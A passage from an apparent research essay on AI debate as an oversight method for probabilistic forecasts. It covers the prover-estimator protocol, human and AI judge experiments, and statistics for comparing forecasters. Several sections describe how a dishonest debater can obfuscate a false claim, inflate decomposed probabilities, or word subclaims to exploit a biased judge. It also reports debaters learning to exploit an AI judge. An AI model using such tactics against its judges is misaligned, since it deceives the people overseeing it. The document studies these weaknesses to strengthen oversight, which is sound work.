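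The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by *k*. When asked for the two halves, this debater estimates each with the rule of thumb, finds that the estimates fall short of the claimed total by about *k*, and adds half of the shortfall to each. Both halves are now too high by about *k*/2, which is well within the rule's normal error. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong but can't tell which half to challenge, so has to pick one at random. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way, which leaves each part too high by about *k*/4.

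Suppose the claimed total is 8 too high and the range contains 1,024 intervals short enough for the judge to count. After ten rounds of halving, the debaters reach one of these intervals. At most 8 of the 1,024 have a wrong count, so the honest debater has less than a 1% chance of reaching one. The judge will therefore almost certainly find the count correct and rule for the liar.

A debater can use the same trick on a forecast split into parts. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that pelacarsen works, and A wants the judge to believe 70%. A lists several things that must all go right and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones went right. The more parts A lists, the less A has to inflate each probability. The last column of the table assumes that a share of raters could stand in for the probability, and gives the number of raters needed to measure that share to within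 half the gap at 95% confidence.

| Parts that must all go right | Each part, for a total of 40% | Each part, for a total of 70% | Gap | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 30 points | about 80 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 96.5% | 5.3 points | about 2,700 |
| 20 | 95.5% | 98.2% | 2.7 points | about 10,000 |
| 50 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | about 60,000 |

With twenty parts, B would have to persuade the judge that 98% should have been 95.5%. Few judges have opinions that precise, and B may not either.

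B does better by challenging all of A's numbers together. Suppose B's own estimate of each of ten parts has a standard error of 5 points, and these errors are independent. If A's number for one part is 5.3 points too high, the difference could easily come from B's own error. But the standard error of B's average over all ten parts is 5/√10, or 1.6 points, and an average excess of 5.3 points is more than three times that. B can also argue about the total directly, for example from the approval rate of phase 3 drugs. The honest debater in the counting example had this kind of knowledge and lost because the rules reduced every dispute to a dispute about one part. A debate about a decomposed forecast should therefore let B challenge the total without having to say which part is wrong.

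### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with a broader version of this problem, known as obfuscated arguments. A debater splits a false claim into parts so that at least one must be false, but neither debater can find out which. The paper's example is a large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false but can't identify a range that does.

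Their solution is to let the opponent be uncertain. A, the prover, answers the main question and splits it into subclaims. B, the estimator, doesn't have to find a flaw and only gives probabilities. A round goes like this:

1. B has already given a probability for the current claim. A says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
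4. The rules work out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim. If the implied figure differs from B's earlier one in the direction A predicted, A gains in proportion to the difference and B loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, A loses.
5. A picks one subclaim, and it becomes the current claim of the next round.

Suppose B gave the main claim 60%, A said this was too low, and B's numbers for the subclaims imply 80%. A gains, on average, 0.20 times the stake for that round. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining claim directly, and this answer replaces the implied figure. The stakes rise each round, so catching B in a later round makes up for all of A's earlier losses. A also gets a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability B gives to A's answer.

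Suppose A splits a false claim into four parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, but nobody can tell which. B gives the main claim 0% and says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each part has a 75% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so A gains nothing from that round. A then picks a part and says that 75% is too low. The part is true three times in four, which gains A 0.25, and false one time in four, which loses A 0.75, so A's average gain is zero. B does have to say how the parts are related. If B had treated them as independent, the probability that all four are true would be 0.75⁴, or 32%, which contradicts the 0% for the main claim, and A could gain the difference.

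Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can do this in general. For any strategy A uses, B has a way of choosing probabilities that A can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and it takes only moderately more computing than A's strategy. But each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on B's computing by about eight, so A can use only a few at a time. The proof's procedure for constructing B's strategy also needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such a strategy instead.

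Debaters in these protocols state credences about claims that are already true or false. "Pelacarsen will work" isn't a suitable main claim while the trial is running, because splitting it never produces parts from which a judge could work out the answer. "The evidence supports a probability of at least 55%" might be suitable, if a judge could settle the small claims about evidence that it is eventually split into. Even then, the last round is risky. If the remaining claim deserves 70% and the judge treats anything above 50% as a yes, B loses 0.30 by saying 70% when A answers "too low", so B would learn to say 100%.

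A can also exploit a judge who is inconsistent. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, Charlie Steiner supposed that people always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Because A writes the subclaims, A can word them so that the judge's answers contradict one another. B must then disagree with either the judge or B's own earlier numbers, and loses either way. Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue and could be a problem even without debate. The clinicians' different reactions to "20 out of 100" and "20%" suggest that A could easily find such wordings.

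### When a forecast is stable

The protocol works for an honest A only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only limited error in the main claim. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, no matter which errors occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The claim becomes less stable as the evidence approaches an even split. If 55% of the studies are favourable, errors in one eleventh of those are enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 11. If 51% are favourable, ρ is 51.

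Forecasts behave similarly. In an earlier example, A's ten clues and B's one strong clue put the probability that pelacarsen works at 70%. Suppose the debaters argue over whether the probability is at least 55%, the midpoint between A's 70% and B's 40%. Three of A's ten clues would have to be worthless to change the answer, so ρ is about 3.3. If they argue over whether it is at least 65% instead, one worthless clue is enough to change the answer, so ρ is 10. The protocol therefore works better for coarse comparisons of probabilities than for fine ones.

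Instability lowers the average reward that an honest A can be sure of. If the debate splits a claim *d* times and the stake in the last round is 1, that reward is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With three splits, it is about 1/120 if ρ is 3.3, and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Training would need a very large number of debates to detect a reward of 1/10,000 among random wins and losses.

Forecasts that need many things to go right are also a poor fit. If ten conditions must all hold and each has a 1% chance of failing, the forecast can have a 10% chance of failing, so ρ is 10. The protocol then has no advantage over searching through all the parts. The 2025 summary described a stricter requirement, that 90% confidence in each subclaim should give about 95% confidence in the main claim. Barnes objected that this rules out any argument in which errors accumulate. The revised definition allows such arguments, but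 with only a tiny reward.

A can sometimes make an argument more stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each part and going with the majority. If three independent reports are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If all three repeat one source, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The protocol doesn't check independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that users must establish it by other means. A mistake about independence can let a false claim win, whereas an unstable argument without voting makes the debate less useful but not less safe, because B can still beat a false claim.

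Another problem is that the debaters have hardly any reason to argue about the size of small risks, because A's reward is proportional to the difference between two probabilities. Showing that a 1% risk is really 0.1% earns A only 0.009 times the stake, the same as showing that a 50% risk is really 49.1%. When the risk is of a catastrophe, the tenfold correction matters much more.

### A test with trained models

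In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model by current standards. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the last claim several times and using the majority verdict.

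Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration to lower its Brier score on the subclaims, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct final answers. For comparison, they ran debates on 300 questions without updating either model.

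Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

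Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory aren't necessarily ones that models can learn from through gradient-based training, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps. They call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The prover couldn't split a claim sensibly at the start, played against a weak estimator under a noisy judge, and received only about 20 updates in 100 iterations. Their abstract refers to agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover changed too little to have learned much exploitation.

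They don't think the result refutes the protocol. The debates were too short for obfuscated arguments to arise, so the experiment didn't test the protocol on the problem it is meant to solve. They recommend that a future attempt first make sure the judge's answers are consistent, then train the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then let the two models compete.

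## What debate experiments have measured about uncertain answers

Experiments with human judges have gone better than that small training run. In several, people answered questions more accurately after reading a debate, and the researchers also recorded each judge's confidence as a percentage. But every question had a fixed answer, so it takes care to work out what those percentages imply for a debate whose correct answer is 70%.

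### How sure the judges were

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 New York University employees, 12 of them undergraduates on the debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge stated a credence at every turn and decided when to stop. Each extra round took 0.05 off the judge's logarithmic score. Judges earned the same hourly wage regardless of their scores, but a leaderboard ranked them by average score.

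Judges answered correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but their credences were less impressive. To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' final answers into ten-point bands of credence and compared the credence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap was 11 points in debates between humans and 17 in consultancies. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident when their credence was below 90% and overconfident when it was above. When they gave 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time.

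A logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores log₂ 0.01, or −6.64, while one who always says 50% scores −1. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, so they would have averaged −0.83 if they had reported 74% confidence in their chosen answer every time. They actually averaged −1.24, or −1.04 without the penalty for using about four rounds, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. Debate judges did better, averaging about −0.75 without the penalty, but they would have averaged −0.63 by reporting 84% confidence every time. These judges' credences were therefore less reliable than their verdicts as a basis for rewarding debaters.

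A judge can be well calibrated despite learning little from a debate. Michael and colleagues also ran debates between two copies of GPT-4. Judges in these debates had the lowest calibration error of any condition, measured over all turns. Their credences were often between 50% and 60%, a range in which they happened to be accurate, but on average each round gave them almost no information.

In a 2024 experiment with AI debaters, human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without a debate. The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging for questions where one side is arguing for the true answer.

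### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues held debates about short stories the judges hadn't read, and in 91% of the debates the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. A 2025 experiment instead recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They assessed factual claims about COVID-19 or climate change after hearing either a debate between two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser, a format called consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 points more than consultancy did, and also improved calibration. On the COVID-19 claims, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

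Debate's advantage over consultancy on those claims was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, but the statistical test for a difference between the two groups was inconclusive (p = .13). Both groups were about equally accurate after debates.

These experiments treat the judge's starting belief as a bias for debate to overcome. That makes sense when the answer is a fact, but a forecast should depend partly on the starting belief. In the earlier example, the same ten clues raised a starting probability of 50% to 93%, and one of 10% to 61%. A judge who learned to ignore all prior beliefs would do well on the COVID-19 claims but badly on the pelacarsen question, unless one of the debaters supplied a base rate.

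*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, used topics on which people have weaker opinions. Its 507 judges, recruited online, considered ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. For supersonic aircraft, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Most judges then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Those in the consultancy condition questioned a single AI instead.

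| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

After judges read a debate about a question, their accuracy on that question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of the 92 judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Most of the gain came from judges who started with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

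The evidence that judges improved is stronger than the evidence that they ended up better than chance. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, at least 57.6% of them would be right about one time in eleven. But two other groups also read debates and answered before a group discussion. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 judges were right before the debate and 190, or 58.6%, were right after it. Coin-tossing would reach 58.6% only about one time in a thousand. So debate helped these judges, though about four in ten still had the wrong answer.

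In the last condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to the second question, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary condition. This evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

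They also sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result with human judges. Letting judges discuss the debate did not raise accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Voting suits a question with two possible answers. If three judges gave pelacarsen 60%, 70% and 80%, they would all vote "yes" and the result would omit their probabilities, whereas averaging their credences would give 70%.

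Consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, and debate raised confidence by 10 points with a real gain in accuracy. Confidence did carry some information, because judges who reported at least 85 after a debate were right 75% of the time. But an answer of 70 doesn't mean that the judge saw a 70% chance of being right, because the scale ran from 0 for "not at all confident" to 100 for "extremely confident". Someone guessing between two statements could reasonably answer 0, although their credence in either statement would be 50%.

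One of the questions resembles a forecast. Judges had to decide whether the consultancy McKinsey expects 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, or expects the first one by then. The correct answer depends only on what McKinsey estimated, not on how many computers exist in 2030.

None of the human-judged debates described here had a probability as its correct answer, and according to the study's appendix, debate experiments mostly use questions with a verifiable answer. The debates were also free-form: debaters could argue largely as they liked, and no rule divided the question into smaller claims. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

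### 70% sure, or sure that it's 70%

A judge's answer of 70% may mean the judge lacks information, or it may be the correct answer, as with pelacarsen. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine showing the judge all of the debaters' evidence. A judge who was 70% sure that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights would move to nearly 100%, but a judge who answered 70% for pelacarsen would stay at 70%.

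In the second case, good calibration on facts still shows that the judge treats 70% as a probability rather than a yes. It also shows some skill at deciding how far to trust a debater, which a judge of forecasts needs too. The evidence for a forecast includes ordinary facts, such as whether A has quoted the results of an earlier trial correctly, so a judge who is easily fooled about facts will be fooled about that evidence.

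Good calibration on factual questions doesn't show that a judge knows when to stop moving towards certainty. On those questions, more good evidence should normally push the credence towards 0% or 100%, and the judges had plenty of chances to learn this because Michael and colleagues told them the correct answer after every debate. Suppose a judge has learned from such practice that when one debater argues clearly better, that debater's answer is right 90% of the time. In the pelacarsen debate, A argues for "yes" and clearly does better than B, because more of the evidence favours the drug, so the judge says 90%. That would be well calibrated for questions about short stories. Here the target probability is 70%, so the judge's habit adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score.

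The experiments also don't show whether the judge would combine evidence correctly. In a debate about a story, a single quotation can settle the question, and the judge's main task is to notice it. The judge doesn't have to consider whether ten clues come from one source, or how often similar drugs succeed.

Researchers know roughly how well a perfect judge could do on factual questions. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, since some of their questions turned out to have doubtful answers. For forecasts, the ceiling is unknown. A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still miss large differences between events, like the forecaster who gave every phase 3 drug the same 60%. From the outcomes and such a judge's forecasts alone, no one could tell that a better judge was possible.

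Questions with doubtful answers are the closest thing in Michael and colleagues' data to a debate whose true answer is a probability. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the answer marked as correct was in fact correct, and 10% of the time they called it totally ambiguous. The judge's task was to pick the option that the question's writer had marked. On a truly ambiguous question, even someone who had read the whole story would be near 50%, so the best result a debate could produce was a judge who was also near 50%. Michael and colleaguesized these questions as 50/50 when they estimated the highest accuracy judges could reach, but the scoring rule still rewarded judges for being confident in the marked option.

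A cleaner test wouldn't be hard to build. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, the debaters can see that 70 are red, and the judge has to give the probability that a random draw will be red. The correct answer is 70%, and researchers could score the judge against it without drawing a ball. If each debater may show only five balls, the one arguing for a higher probability will show five red ones, the other will show five of another colour, and a judge who only counts the balls shown will say 50%.

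### AI models forecasting together

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested AI models, without a judge, on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had resolved after the models' training data ended and before the analysis. Three models first forecast each question separately. Each then read the forecasts and reasoning of all three and gave a new forecast. The group's answer was the median of the new forecasts.

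The measure was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.693. In groups combining GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, deliberation cut log loss from 0.501 to 0.481 when all three had the same background information (p = .017). When each had different information, log loss fell by 0.022, but the results varied more and the change wasn't significant (p = .18). In groups of three copies of one model, log loss rose slightly, by 0.008 and 0.020, and neither change was significant.

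An improvement of 0.020 is small, equivalent to the typical probability given to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rising from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm also ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction multiplies the lowest p-value by four, which gives .068, above the usual threshold of .05.

The researchers had expected deliberation to help by letting the models pool what they knew. However, the background information, which an AI had condensed from Metaculus comments, didn't significantly improve even the models' first forecasts, so the models probably had little useful information to pool.

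In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They gave the most relevant half to all three copies of one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and divided the rest so that each copy had some documents the others lacked. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

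If three forecasters make the same error, averaging their forecasts removes none of it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as Li and colleagues derive for an even split under idealised assumptions, averaging removes a third of the error variance. But the forecasters have to exchange reasons as well as numbers, because the others can learn very little from a bare "80%" about the document it was based on.

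The method's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 77.9% of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.178, 12–18% better than those of the strongest alternatives, and most of that gain disappeared when the models all had the same documents or couldn't read one another's reasons. The three forecasters were copies of one model, so using different models evidently isn't essential if the forecasters' evidence differs enough.

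Li and colleagues combine the final forecasts by averaging their log odds, weighting each forecast by how far its log odds are from zero. A forecast of 50% therefore has no weight, so if two models forecast 50% and the third forecasts 90%, the group's forecast is 90%. This can work when an extreme forecast usually reflects strong private evidence and nobody gains by exaggerating. It would be dangerous in a debate, because debaters who wanted influence would quickly learn to exaggerate, and a debater with good evidence for 50% would have no effect on the result.

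Both experiments are weak evidence about debate because the models were all trying to be accurate and could revise their forecasts, whereas debaters want to win and have a reason to leave out whatever helps the other side. The forecaster reading the arguments was also about as capable as the ones who wrote them, whereas a debate judge knows less than the debaters and can't check most of what they say. The experiments show that cooperating models can learn something useful from each other's reasoning about uncertain events, but they don't address the harder question of whether a person can learn it from two advocates.

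To find out, researchers could adapt the same design by asking human judges for a probability before and after they read a debate on each of several hundred unresolved questions, then comparing the log loss once the answers were known. If the changes in log loss varied as much as they did in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups, the study would need between about 270 and 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02. It would need fewer if debate helped people more than deliberation helped the models.

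### Debates before AI judges

AI judges could handle that many questions cheaply, but their results on factual questions are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 85.3% to 79.0%, not a significant change. The stronger models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. Forecasts would avoid this problem, because a model can't have memorised the result of a trial that was still running when its training data ended.

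Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only if the judge is already capable enough. In their tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level.

Researchers also need checkable answers when they train debaters. In the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, debaters trained by arguing before an AI judge became both more accurate at mathematics and better at exploiting the judge. An answer key lets researchers separate these two effects. If training on forecasts raised the judge's estimate in the pelacarsen debate from 70% to 85%, researchers couldn't tell from the trial's single result whether the debaters had found better evidence or a better way to exploit the judge.

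## What an outcome can show about which debater was closer

The result of one trial is weak evidence about which debater was closer to the target probability, and Bayes's rule shows how weak. Suppose that in a debate about another drug, debater A says 70% and debater B says 60%. The target is 70%, but the person grading the debate knows only that one of the two numbers is right and initially considers them equally likely.

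If the drug works, the odds that A was closer rise by a factor of 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and the grader's credence in A should go from 50% to 54%. If the drug fails, the factor is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the credence should fall to 43%. Failure changes the credence more because both debaters thought it was the less likely result. In the pelacarsen debate, where A said 70% and B said 40%, the failed trial should have lowered a grader's credence in A from 50% to 33%, which is evidence against A but far from a refutation.

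Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give this rule a general justification. Each forecaster's grade is the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the sum of the two forecasters' probabilities for that outcome. For a series of events, the grader first multiplies each forecaster's probabilities together. Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved that this is essentially the only rule that ignores who the forecasters are, seldom comes out strongly against a forecaster who is right, and gives a forecaster some chance of ranking higher when the results are ones they thought relatively likely.

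The rule also works when both forecasters are wrong. If the true chance of rain is 50% each day, and one forecaster always says 60% and the other 10%, the grade will increasingly favour the one who says 60% over many days. But which forecaster is closer can then depend on the measure. If the true chance of an accident is 10%, a forecast of 1% is 9 points away and one of 20% is 10 points away, so the Brier score slightly favours 1%. The likelihood rule strongly favours 20%, because it heavily penalises a forecast of 1% whenever an accident happens.

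### The outcome as a judge

Suppose a grader ignores the arguments, names A when the drug works and names B when it fails. If A's 70% and B's 60% are equally likely to be right, this grader picks the right debater with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%. In general, the grader's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two debaters' probabilities. A human judge is therefore a better guide than the outcome if they can tell from the arguments which debater is closer in 60% of such debates, and they don't have to wait for the outcome. With a gap of 30 points, as in the pelacarsen debate, the judge would have to be right more than 65% of the time to do better than the outcome.

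Errors from relying on outcomes are mostly due to luck, so they average out over many debates. This is an advantage over relying on a judge who falls for vivid stories, because that judge will keep making the same mistake.

The debater with the better Brier score on a single question may not be the one who was closer to the true probability. Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of working, and A says 70% while B says 60%. If the drug works, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.16. If it fails, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36, so B gets the better (lower) score 30% of the time despite being the worse forecaster. If B had said 80% instead, B would get the better score whenever the drug worked, which is 70% of the time. A grader who counted how many such questions each debater won would rank this B far ahead, and adding more questions would make the grader more confident in that wrong ranking.

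The solution is to add up the differences in score. B, who says 80%, gains 0.05 on A with each success and loses 0.15 with each failure. With successes 70% of the time, A gains an average of 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.010 per question. If organisers pay each debater the difference between the two Brier scores, the contest stays zero-sum and each debater does best by reporting an honest probability, but a fixed prize for the better score rewards exaggeration.

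### How many questions it takes

With A at 70% and B at 60%, A's average lead is also 0.010 per question (0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13). The lead's standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, about nine times the average. A grader would need about 520 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage, using a test that would favour A only 5% of the time if the two were equally good. That number comes from (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.092/0.010)².

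In the table, A's number is always the target.

| A and B | Credence in A if the event happens | Credence in A if it doesn't | Chance that B scores better on one question | A's average lead | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 54% | 43% | 30% | 0.010 | 0.092 | about 520 |
| 70% and 80% | 47% | 60% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.092 | about 520 |
| 70% and 40% | 64% | 33% | 30% | 0.090 | 0.275 | about 58 |
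| 90% and 60% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.180 | about 25 |

The number of questions is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the target, and inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. In the last row, the number falls from 520 to 25, mostly because the gap is wider, which divides the number by nine. The rest of the fall comes from the target being closer to certainty, which makes outcomes less variable.

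Ruling out a tie takes 520 questions, where a tie means that such events happen 65% of the time. A grader who assumes that the right number is either exactly 70% or exactly 60% needs only about 140, because those two numbers are 10 points apart and each is only 5 points from 65%. That assumption is hard to defend in a real debate, where both numbers are probably somewhat wrong.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study from the forecasting site Metaculus, varied the true probability from question to question. One forecaster always gave the true probability, and another missed it by 6.5 points on average. The second forecaster won about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. A reader objected that a difference too small to show up in 100 questions may not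 matter. The author replied that being consistently wrong by 10 points does matter. That seems right, because someone who acts only above 65% would make the wrong decision whenever the error moved the forecast across that threshold.

The debaters must also answer the same questions. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives an example of two diagnosticians with average Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. Forecasting 10% for every patient would have scored 0.09 on the first group, and forecasting 45% for every patient would have scored about 0.25 on the second. So the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better, even though the first had the lower score. Two debaters who face each other avoid this problem, but a ranking of debaters who met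 on different topics would not.

A fixed sample size also works only if the grader waits until the end to check the results. A grader who checks after every outcome and stops as soon as A is significantly ahead will too often be fooled by a lucky run. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers methods that remain valid under continuous checking and require no assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

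### Linked questions and wrong answer keys

The calculation so far assumes that the outcomes of the questions are independent. Suppose ten of the questions are about drugs that lower Lp(a). If lowering Lp(a) doesn't protect the heart, most of these drugs will fail, and whichever debater gave the lower probabilities of success will win most of the ten questions for the same reason.

If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of *r*, the grader needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many questions as if they were all independent. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the grader needs about 1,460 questions instead of 520. If the questions in a group always came out the same way, the grader would need 5,200. The increase is largest when the same debater gives the higher probability throughout a group. If A is higher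 on half of the questions and B on the other half, an unexpected event that affects the whole group helps A on some questions and B on others, so its effects partly cancel out.

Large question sets can therefore hold less information than their size suggests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark with 72,136 yes-or-no markets from only 1,367 events, or about 53 per event. A single basketball final settles every market on who will win the championship. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 varied questions, partly to avoid this loss of statistical power. Even so, 121 of them were about diplomacy in the Gaza war, where one agreement could settle many questions.

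Errors in the answer key also increase the number of questions needed. Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents to determine the outcomes, and estimated an error rate of about 5%. Half of the errors they found were questions that the agents should have thrown out. If 5% of outcomes were reversed, events with a true chance of 70% would appear to happen 68% of the time. That is 3 points instead of 5 above the 65% at which A and B tie, and the number of questions needed would rise from 520 to about 1,500.

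### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster's own record can be misleading however many outcomes it covers, so organisers can't reliably replace the contest by checking each debater's record separately.

A calibrated forecaster may know very little, like the one who gave every phase 3 drug the same 60%. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to randomise, because if the forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain after every forecast below 50% and keep it dry after all the others.

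One method is to keep a record of how often it has rained after each forecast. Suppose it has rained more than 40% of the time after forecasts of 40%, and less than 50% of the time after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. Rain would worsen the record if the forecast was 40% and improve it if the forecast was 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite, so with suitable odds the errors stay small relative to the number of days. Unless some forecast has a perfect record, there is always a neighbouring pair like this, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low.

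Other tests have the same weakness. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, recounts a result that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 and later extended with Wojciech Olszewski. If a test gives its verdict after a finite time and almost never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. The reasoning treats the test as a game against Nature. Whatever process Nature chooses, the true forecast would pass. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy passes against every process.

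In a simple example from Pomatto, a forecaster passes a test by giving the actual sequence of results a higher probability than a fixed benchmark does. Over ten days of rain or no rain, there are 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster picks one at random, lowers its probability from the benchmark value to zero, and spreads the difference over the other 1,023. Each of those now has slightly more than its benchmark probability, so the forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs and has at least a 99.9% chance of passing.

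Some tests of a single forecaster can work, but they require the tester to know something already. Pomatto shows that a test can work if a theory sufficiently limits which processes are possible. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) has the tester make forecasts too. The expert passes only by giving the results a higher probability than the tester did and continuing to disagree with the tester. Without the second condition, an expert could get ahead by luck and then copy the tester forever. An expert who knows the truth can fail this test, but only if the tester's forecasts approach the truth so quickly that the expert is hardly needed. Debate organisers could similarly record the judge's credence before each debate and check whether a debater's probabilities improve on it.

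### Testing two forecasters against each other

Comparing two forecasters helps because an uninformed one can't predict what an informed rival will say. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, studied a test that picks whichever of two experts gave the results the higher probability. If one expert knows the true probabilities, the other is unlikely to win unless their forecasts are nearly the same in all but a limited number of periods. That limit doesn't depend on the uninformed expert's strategy.

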